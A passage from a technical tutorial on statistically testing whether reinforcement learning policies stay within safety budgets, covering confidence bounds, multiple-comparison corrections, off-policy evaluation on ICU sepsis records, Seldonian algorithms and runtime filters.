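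In less extreme cases, a sample with too few costly episodes lowers both C̄ and s, so the safety margin shrinks just when the estimate is too low. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, found a similar problem in simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions marked right or wrong, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which recalculates the average on thousands of random resamples of the data, also contained the true score too rarely. The bootstrap cannot help in the example above, because every resample of 100 zeros is all zeros.

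*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage that essentially rules out exact confidence intervals for a mean without some further assumption, such as known limits on the values. A cost too rare to appear in the sample could still be large enough to raise the mean by any amount.

The operator therefore needs a maximum cost per episode, B. In a navigation task with 1,000 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, B is 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a bound that holds for any sample size:

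upper bound = C̄ + B √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

where α is the accepted risk of error, here 0.05. This bound is very cautious. With B = 1,000 and 1,000 episodes it adds 38.7 to the measured mean, so even a policy with no recorded cost would fail a budget of 25. The empirical Bernstein bound is usually tighter because it uses the measured spread:

upper bound = C̄ + s √(2 ln(2/α) / n) + 7B ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

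Suppose the measured mean cost is 22, the standard deviation is 30 and the budget is 25. Showing that the policy is within budget then takes about 270 episodes with the normal approximation, 4,700 with the Bernstein bound and 166,000 with Hoeffding's. The normal approximation is reasonable if costs are spread over many episodes. If a few episodes account for most of the total cost, the operator should use the Bernstein bound.

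When nearly all episodes have zero cost, a simpler way to bound the mean cost is to bound the share of episodes with nonzero cost and multiply that bound by B, the maximum cost per episode. After 100 episodes with zero cost, the true share could still be almost 3 percent. If B is 5,000, the mean cost could be as high as 148, so the policy in the example would correctly fail.

### What a clean record shows

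A violation rate is the share of episodes in which something forbidden happens. If k of n episodes contain a violation, the estimate is k/n. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the rate p̄ at which k or fewer violations would occur with a probability of exactly 5 percent:

Σ (n choose i) p̄ⁱ (1 − p̄)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

*CORE-RL* uses this method because its confidence level holds for every sample size and every true rate, provided the episodes are independent. With no violations, the formula reduces to

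(1 − p̄)ⁿ = 0.05, so p̄ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 10 episodes without a violation, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 26 percent. After 300, it is 0.99 percent. A policy with a violation in 1 percent of episodes has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 episodes without one. The table gives the number of episodes needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is within a given limit.

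| Limit on the violation rate | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary on average. For 300 clean episodes, a one-sided Wilson bound is 0.89 percent. But a policy with a true rate of 0.9 percent has a 6.6 percent chance of producing 300 clean episodes, which is more than the 5 percent risk the operator accepted, so the wider Clopper–Pearson bound is the better choice for a safety limit.

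The operator must also choose the number of episodes in advance. Suppose the operator runs 299 episodes to show a rate of at most 1 percent, sees one violation, and continues to 473 in the hope of qualifying under the next column, which allows one violation. A policy with a true rate of 1 percent now has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5 percent to 7.6 percent. *Physical AI* likewise warns that bounds for a fixed sample are not valid if the tester stops when the results look good. Sequential tests allow early stopping because their thresholds account for repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a sequential test for comparing robot policies, using either graded scores or success and failure, and reports that it reduces the number of trials.

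### Variation between episodes and between seeds

*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes the seeds that set up test episodes from the seeds that start training runs. Changing a test seed puts the same policy in a new situation, while changing a training seed produces a new policy.

An operator who is about to deploy one trained policy needs many test episodes of that policy. Good results from other training seeds do not make it any safer. Someone who wants to judge the algorithm, perhaps because the operator will retrain the robot every month, needs many training seeds. With m seeds and n episodes for each, the variance of the overall mean is

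σ²_seed / m + σ²_episode / (mn)

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the policies' true mean costs and σ_episode is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Suppose these are 10 and 30. Ten seeds with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 3.2. An analyst who treated the 10,000 episodes as independent would report 0.3, a tenth of the correct figure. Running more episodes would barely help. A hundred seeds with 100 episodes each would reduce the standard error to 1.0, at ten times the cost of training.

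In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained eight methods with ten seeds each. For each seed, they used periodic ten-episode evaluations to choose one checkpoint, then ran it for 1,000 episodes, for a total of 10,000 per method. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding path as closely as possible while staying in its lane, even though the path sometimes left the lane. An episode counted as safe only if the vehicle stayed within its limits at every step. The table shows five of the methods.

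| Method | Safe episodes, all seeds | Interquartile mean over seeds | Worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| SAC with a high fixed penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The interquartile mean leaves out roughly the best and worst quarters of the seeds, so it is a steadier summary of an algorithm when there are few runs. It is a poor guide for choosing a single policy to deploy, because it leaves out the most dangerous ones. The SAC-Lagrangian figures could come from three policies that were safe in every episode and seven that never were. Any of the three might then be acceptable, although "30 percent safe" would not describe any of the ten policies.

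Yun and colleagues' PS2-RL adjusts each action so that a backup policy can still bring the vehicle to safety. Its ten tested policies had no violations in 1,000 episodes each, so with 95 percent confidence their average violation rate is at most 0.03 percent. For any single policy, the 1,000 episodes give a weaker bound of 0.3 percent. The two bounds are compatible because one policy could have a rate of 0.3 percent while the other nine have a rate of zero.

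Yun and colleagues also prove that PS2-RL is safe if the model of the vehicle's motion is exact. SAC with a high penalty has no such proof, but it was also safe in every test episode on this task, so the test alone doesn't distinguish the two methods' safety. On a harder task, in which a drone flies a loop under a low ceiling, SAC with a high penalty was safe in 99.9 percent of episodes and PS2-RL was again safe in all of them.

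### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Testing many candidates creates a further problem, even if each test is sound. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true mean cost of 27, so none is within the budget of 25, and the operator measures each with a standard error of 3. A single candidate measures 25 or less with a probability of 25 percent. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − 0.7475²⁰ = 99.7 percent

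where 0.7475 is the chance that one candidate measures above 25. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 21.4 on average. An operator who tests all 20 and keeps one that measures within budget will therefore almost always end up with an infeasible policy and a reassuring test result.

This calculation assumes that the measurement errors are independent. Candidates tested on the same episodes, or taken as checkpoints from the same training run, tend to have errors in the same direction, which lowers the chance that at least one will have a measured cost within budget.

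Requiring the upper bound to be within budget lowers each candidate's chance of passing to 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is still 19 percent. If their true mean costs were just above 25, that chance would be 64 percent. Measured returns have the same bias, since the highest one is probably due in part to luck.

### Fresh episodes and stricter bounds

The simplest remedy is to choose a candidate on one set of episodes and test it on another. In the example, the candidate that measured 21.4 during selection would measure about 27 on average in the new test, and its upper bound would be within budget only 1 percent of the time. The operator then has to accept the result, because testing the runner-up after a failure, and then the third candidate, would bring back the selection problem.

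An operator who wants to test several candidates can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and a total risk of 5 percent, each gets 0.25 percent, and the factor 1.645 in the upper bound rises to 2.81. To show a violation rate of at most 1 percent, the operator then needs 597 clean episodes for each of the 20 candidates instead of 299, only about twice as many.

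*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses both remedies. Its final test runs the candidate policies and a reference policy on the same fresh scenarios, so a scenario where a candidate and the reference both succeed or both fail adds nothing to the measured difference between them. A Bonferroni-type correction makes the confidence bounds hold for all candidates at once. A candidate passes if its lower bound puts its success rate at most five percentage points below the reference's. The paper then selects the passing policy that communicates least.

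### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this approach into a general procedure. They designed it for tuning prediction models, such as image classifiers, but the same steps work for a list of finished policies:

1. Fix the candidates, the budget d and the accepted risk of error, δ.
2. For each candidate, state the hypothesis to disprove, which is that its mean cost exceeds d.
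3. Run n fresh episodes and compute a p-value for each candidate.
4. Approve candidates with a rule that keeps the chance of even one false approval at or below δ.
5. Choose the approved candidate with the highest return, or none if the list is empty.

A p-value measures how surprising the results would be if the candidate were over budget. It must fall at or below 0.05, for example, with a probability of at most 5 percent in that case. For a limit q on the violation rate, the p-value is the probability of k or fewer violations in n episodes when the true rate is q. For costs between 0 and B, let x = C̄/B and y = d/B. If x is below y, Angelopoulos and colleagues use

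p = min(exp(−n h), e × P(Bin(n, y) ≤ ⌈nx⌉))

with h = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

Here Bin(n, y) is the number of successes in n trials that each succeed with probability y, and ⌈nx⌉ is nx rounded up. They use the central limit theorem instead, despite the weakness described above, if costs have no known maximum.

The rule in step 4 can be the Bonferroni correction, which approves candidates with a p-value of at most δ/N, where N is the number of candidates. Fixed sequence testing is often more powerful. The operator orders the candidates before seeing the test results, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ because an unsafe policy can be approved only if the first over-budget candidate in the order passes, which happens with a probability of at most δ. If that candidate fails, testing stops before reaching any other over-budget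 candidate.

The guarantee covers all approved candidates at once, so the operator can choose among them by return on the same episodes without weakening the guarantee. The chosen candidate's measured return will still be biased somewhat upward, so an unbiased estimate requires new episodes. If there are several budgets, each candidate's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the separate budgets.

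### Pareto Testing

Fixed sequence testing works well only if the order is good, because one failure at the start ends the test. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, find an order from separate data:

1. Divide the episodes into a selection set and a test set.
2. On the selection set, estimate every candidate's return and mean cost.
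3. Drop each candidate that another one beats on both. The rest form the Pareto front.
4. Order the front by p-value on the selection set, starting with the candidate most clearly within budget.
5. On the test set, test the candidates in that order at level δ until one fails.
6. Choose the candidate with the highest return among those that passed.

In this invented example, the budget is 25, the accepted risk is 5 percent, and every mean cost has a standard error of 1.5.

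| Candidate | Return, selection set | Mean cost, selection set | Mean cost, test set | Upper bound, test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | 18.5 | 21.0 | Passes |
| B | 12 | 21 | 22.0 | 24.5 | Passes |
| C | 11 | 23 | – | – | Dropped, because B is better on both |
| D | 14 | 24 | 24.5 | 27.0 | Fails, so testing stops |
| E | 15 | 30 | – | – | Not tested |

If B also has the higher return on the test set, the operator chooses B. Using the selection estimates alone, the operator would have chosen D, whose mean cost may be above 25. A Bonferroni correction for all five candidates would have raised B's upper bound to 25.5, leaving A as the only option.

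Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried the method on 6,480 settings that make a language model faster but less accurate. They set a limit on the loss of accuracy, accepted a 10 percent risk of exceeding that limit, and repeated the experiment on many random splits of the data. Choosing settings by estimates alone exceeded the limit more than 10 percent of the time, while the methods with a correction exceeded it less often than that. Of the corrected methods, Pareto Testing saved the most computation on all five tasks.

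They also prove that the operator can switch at random between approved settings without losing the guarantee. The same holds for policies when the limit is on mean cost or a violation rate, so an operator could mix A and B. It does not hold for CVaR, because a mixture can break a CVaR limit that both policies meet.

Simulation researchers use a related set of methods called constrained ranking and selection. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (2026) describes procedures that first check whether each option is feasible, then pick the best of those that appear to be. *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems* (2025) mentions others that find the best feasible option with a probability chosen in advance. It also mentions one that divides a fixed number of simulation runs among the options to maximize the chance of choosing correctly,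 which suits an operator whose simulator is slow.

### Separate bounds for each scenario

The air mission study by Bagci and colleagues shows how much a single average can hide. They trained seven methods with three seeds each, for a total of 21 policies, and set a 5 percent limit on the violation rate in each of five scenarios. A mission counted as a violation if it lost more than a tenth of its crewed aircraft, left one with too little fuel or entered closed airspace. Every policy flew the same 200 new missions in each scenario.

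With 200 missions, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is within 5 percent only if there are at most 4 violations. Showing that the rate is above 5 percent takes at least 16, and a count from 5 to 15 is inconclusive. Even a policy with a true rate of 3 percent has 4 or fewer violations only 28 percent of the time.

Bagci and colleagues did not pool missions from different scenarios or seeds, because their violation probabilities differ. For example, one CPO policy had violations in 34 of 1,000 missions. This average of 3.4 percent is within the limit, but all 34 violations occurred in the same scenario, where the policy's rate was 17 percent.

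The paper's own method, HardNet-PPO, restricts the policy to plans that a learned risk model rates as acceptable. When the simulator flew the most likely plan, the three HardNet-PPO policies had at most 5, 4 and 1 violations in any one scenario, so the last two passed in all five scenarios.

Bagci and colleagues did not correct their bounds for multiple comparisons. A single policy named in advance needs no correction, even with five scenarios, because it has to pass in all of them. An operator choosing from all 21 policies would need one. A Bonferroni correction would allow at most 2 violations per scenario, and only the third HardNet-PPO policy would still pass. That policy had one violation in 1,000 missions, partly because it nearly always recommended not flying in two of the five scenarios. A rule of never flying would also pass every test, with a mean reward of 0.34 compared with the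 policy's 0.55.

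## Estimating cost from past records

A hospital cannot try out a candidate policy on patients just to learn whether it is safe, but it has records of how clinicians treated earlier patients and what happened to them. Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. The policy that produced the data is the behaviour policy, μ, which here is whatever the clinicians did.

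Much of the medical research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Clinicians treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) describes a typical set-up. The data come from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. An episode is one patient's stay, and at each four-hour step the clinician chooses a dose of each treatment. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of survival. A cost can count harmful events or decisions that break a medical guideline.

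### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives a past episode more weight if the candidate would have been more likely than the clinicians to make the same decisions. The weight of an episode is a product with one factor per step:

w = π(a₀ | s₀)/μ(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T)/μ(a_T | s_T)

With n recorded episodes,

estimated return = (w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ) / n

estimated mean cost = (w₁C₁ + … + wₙCₙ) / n

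The analyst does not need to know the probabilities of patients' responses to treatment, because they are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio.

In an invented example with a single decision, clinicians gave a high dose to 200 of 1,000 patients, chosen at random, and a low dose to the rest. Of these, 60 high-dose patients and 40 low-dose patients developed a dangerous heart rhythm. The candidate policy would give the high dose to 60 percent of patients, so each high-dose record gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each low-dose record a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If each event has a cost of 1, the policy's estimated mean cost is (3 × 60 + 0.5 × 40)/1,000 = 0.2, twice the clinicians' 0.1. With a budget of 0.15, the hospital can reject the policy without trying it on any patients.

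The estimate is right on average only if the analyst knows μ and the clinicians sometimes took each action the candidate policy might take. Hospitals don't record these probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate μ from the records too.

Actions that no clinician took are more dangerous for the cost estimate than for the return estimate. If the candidate policy would give one patient in ten a dose that appears nowhere in the records, the formula treats those patients as having no reward and no cost. The estimated return is then too low, which is a cautious error, but the estimated cost may also be too low, which can make an unsafe policy appear to meet the budget. The average weight can reveal the problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it would be about 0.9.

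### Twenty patients out of 20,000

Because the weight is a product, long episodes leave very little usable data. Suppose a candidate policy always picks one action, clinicians chose that action half the time, and each stay has ten steps. A patient's treatment matches the policy at every step with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 20,000 records, about 20 match. Each of those gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get a weight of zero.

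Chance easily changes the number of matches by four or five. If 80 percent of the matching patients survived, 15 matches would give an estimated survival rate of 61 percent, and 25 matches would give 102 percent. Weighted importance sampling avoids estimates above 100 percent by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which in this example means averaging over the matching patients. The method generally introduces a small bias, and the estimate still depends on 20 people. If the candidate caused a serious complication in 5 percent of patients, there would be a 36 percent chance that none of the 20 had it, in which case the estimated cost would be zero.

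The amount of usable data depends heavily on how closely the candidate follows normal practice.

| How often clinicians chose the candidate's action | Matching patients out of 20,000 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1,024 |
| 70% | 565 | 35 |
| 90% | 6,974 | 2.9 |

Matching records would be scarcer in the sepsis data than in the example. Choudhary and colleagues had about 17,000 patients, with an average of 13 steps each. If every stay lasted exactly 13 steps, a candidate policy that agreed with clinicians half the time would match the full treatment records of about two patients.

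When weights vary, an analyst can summarise the loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the ten-step example it equals the number of matching patients. In the single-decision example it is 500, so the 1,000 records carry roughly as much information as 500 patients treated under the candidate policy.

Costs that arise early are easier to estimate. An event at the third step depends only on the first three decisions, so the analyst can weight it by the first three ratios and use about 2,500 matching patients instead of 20. Survival depends on the whole stay, so estimating it still relies on the 20. The records may therefore include enough matching patients to show that a candidate causes early harm, but too few to show that it saves lives.

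In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026) limit the candidates to policies that past records can evaluate. They use a decision tree to group patients whom clinicians treated alike, then build policies from the most common treatments in each group. The number of treatments allowed affects how much a policy overlaps with normal practice. They report that such policies can outperform current practice in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. However, this method excludes good treatments that few clinicians use.

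### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does not need any patient to match the candidate from start to finish. It learns a function Q(s, a), the average future cost if the patient is in state s, receives treatment a now, and then receives whatever the candidate would choose. Starting from a rough guess, the analyst repeatedly fits Q to the target

c(s, a) + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the recorded next state and π(s′) is the treatment the candidate would choose there. For a randomised candidate, the last term is an average over its possible choices. The estimated mean cost is the average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over patients' first states. A second function, with r in place of c, gives the return.

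For example, suppose the candidate's first treatment costs 0.1 and leaves half of patients with low blood pressure. Other records show that the candidate's treatment for low blood pressure costs 0.2 on average, while stable patients have no further cost. The estimated total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The records for the first treatment and those for what follows can come from different patients. In the ten-step example, the candidate agrees with about 100,000 of the 200,000 recorded decisions, and FQE can learn from all of them.

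FQE fails where the candidate chooses treatments that are rare in the records. The function then has to extrapolate, and its error passes into the estimate for every earlier step. The analyst still gets a single plausible number, with no warning sign like the weight of 1,024. If the candidate's designer trained it on the same records, the errors are likely to make its cost look too low, because training favours actions whose costs are underestimated.

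Costs are harder to estimate from the records of careful clinicians, who cause few of the events that the hospital wants to count. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that conventional methods learn about costs from abundant unsafe examples. Careful clinicians' records may show which treatments they avoided, but not how much harm those treatments would have done.

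### Simulated patients

An analyst can also use the records to learn a model of how patients respond, then run the candidate policy on simulated patients. This gives a distribution of episode costs, from which the analyst can estimate CVaR as well as the mean. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, use such a "digital twin" to evaluate policies for taking patients off heart pumps.

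Simulating more patients reduces the sampling error but not the errors in the model, so a million simulated patients can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong cost. Small errors also accumulate over an episode. If each step had a 5 percent chance of producing an unrealistic next state, 64 percent of 20-step episodes would contain at least one.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, try to keep the policy where the model is reliable. Their method, OGSRL, uses 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The reward rises as a standard organ-failure score falls. Two safety limits require an oxygen saturation of at least 92 percent and a urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. A further cost, the "guardian", has its own budget and equals 1 whenever the patient's state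 and treatment together are too unlike the records. They train the policy with CPO in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar past cases.

| Policy | Mean total reward | Agreement with clinicians' doses | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 73.5 | – | 6.32% |
| CPO without the guardian | 7.7 | 0.004% | Not available |
| CPO with the guardian | 111.0 | 54.9% | 1.38% |
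| TRPO with the guardian, no physiological limits | 112.3 | 57.1% | 2.32% |

Without the guardian, CPO almost never chose a dose close to the clinicians', and its reward was about a tenth of theirs. Adding the guardian raised its reward to 51 percent above the clinicians' and brought its estimated mortality to 78 percent below theirs. TRPO, which had no limits on oxygen or urine, earned slightly more reward, as expected of a policy with fewer constraints.

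The mortality estimate deserves much less confidence than the comparison with and without the guardian. Yan and colleagues used the same kind of simulator to train the policies and to estimate how many patients would die. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a treatment helps, the policy learns to use it and the estimated mortality falls. The baseline of 6.32 percent leaves out later deaths, because the simulated episodes last 20 steps, a little over three days. In Choudhary and colleagues' data, from the same database, 23 percent of patients died within 90 days.

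Yan and colleagues also prove that the true costs stay within budget with high probability if the designer lowers each budget by enough to cover the model's error, which shrinks as the records grow. The proof assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next.

### What the records leave out

Doctors often choose a treatment for reasons that are not in the records. Suppose a hospital treated 1,000 severely ill patients and 1,000 mildly ill ones, but its records do not show which were which.

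| Dose | Severely ill | Mildly ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 patients, 40% died | 100 patients, 5% died | 36.5% died |
| Low | 100 patients, 50% died | 900 patients, 10% died | 14% died |

The high dose is better for both groups, but it looks far worse overall because clinicians gave it mainly to the sickest patients. An analyst would estimate 14 percent mortality for a policy that always gives the low dose, but the true figure is 30 percent. For a policy that always gives the high dose, the estimate would be 36.5 percent and the true figure 22.5 percent. Importance sampling, FQE and a simulator would all produce this error, and more records of the same kind would not correct it.

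Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, look for a related problem they call "toxic mimicry", in which a model that imitates clinicians learns to give sicker patients less support. This could happen because clinicians may withdraw vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care, even though the patient's condition is getting worse, and the records don't label these decisions.

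One study compared two models, MedDT and HCT-RL, on MIMIC-III. MedDT receives the patient's earlier doses as input and learns to reproduce clinicians' doses. HCT-RL doesn't receive earlier doses, and its training combines a reward with some imitation. MedDT looked at least as good by standard measures. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its FQE score was 65.3, against 63.4. The gap in FQE scores is about equal to the sum of the two stated uncertainties, 1.1 and 0.8, so it is weak evidence that MedDT is better.

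Their test, the Counterfactual Clinical Audit, alters a patient's readings and checks how the recommended treatment changes. In one part, Ren and Liao set every patient's lactate to each of 15 levels and left the other readings alone. Lactate is a warning sign in septic shock, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment. As lactate rose, HCT-RL steadily increased the treatment it recommended, by about 10 percent in all. MedDT reduced its recommended treatment by about 15 percent at moderate to high levels and only partly restored it at the extremes.

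Another part of the test lowered blood pressure, first alone and then with a faster heartbeat and higher lactate. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply in the second, more dangerous case, while MedDT responded almost the same way to both. On newer records from the same hospital, MedDT gave lower doses in the more dangerous case.

The audit found a fault that the standard scores had missed, but it doesn't establish the cause, because Ren and Liao had no labels for comfort care and could not test their explanation directly. The lactate results come from one training seed per model, and raising lactate alone may produce a combination of values that no patient could have. Ren and Liao also say that a policy that passes the audit still needs clinical trials. But the audit needs no estimate of how patients would respond, because it examines only the policy's recommendations. A hospital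 could require a policy to pass the audit as well as stay within the budget on estimated harm.

Errors in preparing the data can also make a policy look better than it is. *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research* (Developments Today) reports on an analysis in *npj Digital Medicine* of a "time-slip" that puts later information into earlier patient states. For instance, if the state for a four-hour block includes a blood pressure reading taken after the dose, the policy seems to anticipate an effect already recorded in its input.

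Estimates also depend on the evaluation method. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data and found that results varied significantly with the metric and with how researchers defined the states, actions and rewards. They also criticise the lack of simple baselines. A hospital should settle on its metric and definitions before it sees any estimates, and should evaluate a few simple policies in the same way for comparison.

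### When the right answer is no new policy

Suppose a hospital has good records and wants a candidate with a higher return, but only if the evidence shows that its cost is acceptable. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose a design for this, which they call Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines the harm and chooses an acceptable risk of error, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

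P(J_c(π̂) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where π̂ is the policy it returns. The probability refers to the data. If the hospital could collect its records afresh many times, the algorithm would return an infeasible policy in at most a share δ of cases. A typical Seldonian algorithm works like the high-confidence test for language models. It splits the records into two sets and uses the first to find a candidate with a high estimated return that seems likely to pass the coming test. It then calculates an upper bound on the candidate's mean cost from the second set. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the hospital keeps its current policy. As with fresh test episodes, the second set loses its value if the hospital keeps testing new candidates on it.

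This work grew out of high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues developed in 2015. Those algorithms guarantee, with high probability, that a new policy's return is no lower than the old one's. This guarantee does not protect patients when a higher return comes with more harm. The Seldonian version lets the user constrain harm separately. In its reinforcement learning form, the budget is the current policy's mean cost, so a new policy must not increase average harm.

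Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. An episode was one day, and the cost measured low blood sugar, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels. A standard algorithm used importance sampling to estimate every policy's return and picked the policy with the highest estimate. Although its reward also penalised low blood sugar, it often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found a better policy with between one and five months of data. Daily episodes help because each involves few decisions, which keeps the importance weights manageable.

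Candidate policies are harder to test on long hospital stays because fewer patients' records match the candidate at every step. If the hospital in the ten-step example reserves 10,000 records for the test, about 10 patients match a candidate whose action clinicians chose half the time at each step. Even if none of them had the complication, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate would be 26 percent, which is above any realistic limit. About 3,500 patients match a candidate whose action clinicians chose 90 percent of the time at each step. If 2 percent of them had the complication, the upper bound would be about 2.4 percent, and the candidate would pass a limit of 3 percent.

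"No solution found" means only that the records do not justify the change. Patients then continue to receive the old treatment, which may be worse, but the hospital can look for a candidate closer to normal practice or run a supervised trial to collect the missing evidence. A more serious weakness is that the guarantee depends on the cost estimate. Hidden reasons for treatment can bias both halves of the records in the same way, so an unsafe candidate can pass. Thomas and colleagues also say that their design does not prevent harms the user never thought of.

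### How a filter changes the figures

A hospital can add a runtime filter that checks each recommended treatment against medical guidelines and replaces any treatment that violates them. The filter and the learned policy together form a new policy with its own return and cost.

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested such a combination on the ICU-Sepsis simulator. They derived four constraints from international sepsis guidelines and trained a policy with CPQ-IQL, a method that learns from past records and penalises violations through a multiplier. They then added the filter. Their abstract gives these averages over five seeds:

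| | CPQ-IQL alone | CPQ-IQL with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violations | 22.88% | 0.41% |
| Survival | 78.4% | Not stated |
| Decisions the filter changed | – | About 21% |

The abstract lists a 97.2 percent reduction in violations, but a drop from 22.88 percent to 0.41 percent is a 98.2 percent reduction.

The survival figure is a bigger problem than this slip. It belongs to the policy without the filter, so the results do not show 78.4 percent survival together with 0.41 percent violations. The filter changes about one decision in five, so most patients would receive different treatment at some point. If the changes fell independently, only 12 percent of patients would have no decision changed in a nine-step stay, which is about the average in this simulator. Survival could rise or fall as a result, and running the filtered policy for new simulated episodes would easily test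 this.

The 78.4 percent figure is also unimpressive for this simulator. Choudhary and colleagues report survival rates of 78 percent for treatments chosen at random, 78 percent for an estimate of the clinicians' policy and 88 percent for the best possible policy. Random treatment does so well because the simulator replaces any treatment that is rare in a given state with an average of the common ones, so a reckless dose does no more harm than a typical one. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to guide medical practice, and it is especially unsuited to showing that extreme treatments are safe.

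The low violation rate also reflects the filter more than patients' health, because Zhang and Mi drew both their constraints and their filter from clinical guidelines. When a filter enforces the same rules that define the cost, the cost falls almost automatically. To find out whether patients are better off, an auditor needs a separate measure of harm, such as dangerous drops in blood pressure.

An analyst who evaluates a filtered policy from past records must use the filtered probabilities in the importance weights. If F(s, a′) is the treatment that the filter gives when the policy recommends a′, then

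π_F(a | s) = the sum of π(a′ | s) over all a′ for which F(s, a′) = a

Suppose the policy recommends a high, medium or low dose with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the filter turns every high dose into a medium one. The filtered probabilities are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. If clinicians gave the medium dose 40 percent of the time, the ratio of the policy's probability to the clinicians' for that dose rises from 1.25 to 2. Using 1.25 would evaluate the unfiltered policy, which won't be used to treat patients.

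A fixed cap on doses can also be the wrong filter. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) describes a learned sepsis policy that often recommended very high vasopressor doses or sudden dose changes. It notes that a fixed cap ignores how much each patient can tolerate. A cap also permits a jump from a very low dose to the highest allowed one, which can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. To prevent such jumps, the filter needs the previous dose as well as the patient's current readings.

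## Ranking the candidates and reporting the choice

Once every candidate has an estimated return and cost, the operator has to choose one or none. Researchers who compare training algorithms face a similar task, and most of the written rules for ranking policies come from their benchmarks.

### Feasible policies first

Ray and colleagues proposed a two-step ranking rule when they released *Safety Gym* in 2019. First, every policy that breaks the constraint ranks below every policy that meets it, whatever their returns. Second, among policies that meet the constraint and have trained for the same number of steps, one ranks above another if it dominates it, meaning that it has a higher return or a lower training cost and is at least as good on the other measure.

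Dominance leaves some pairs of policies unranked. If one feasible policy has a return of 12 and a training cost of 0.02 per step, and another has a return of 10 and a training cost of 0.01, neither dominates. Policies that break the constraint are also unranked. An operator rarely needs to rank them, but a researcher may want to know which method came closest to meeting the constraint.

Whether training cost should count depends on where the training took place. A robot that learned on real streets may have hurt people before anyone tested the finished policy. Training done entirely in a simulator harmed nobody, so the operator can choose the feasible policy with the highest return, as in the original CMDP.

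### Return, violation and cost rate

Ray and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms across tasks with very different scales. They therefore divided each result by that of PPO, a standard training algorithm that in these tests ignored the cost:

normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

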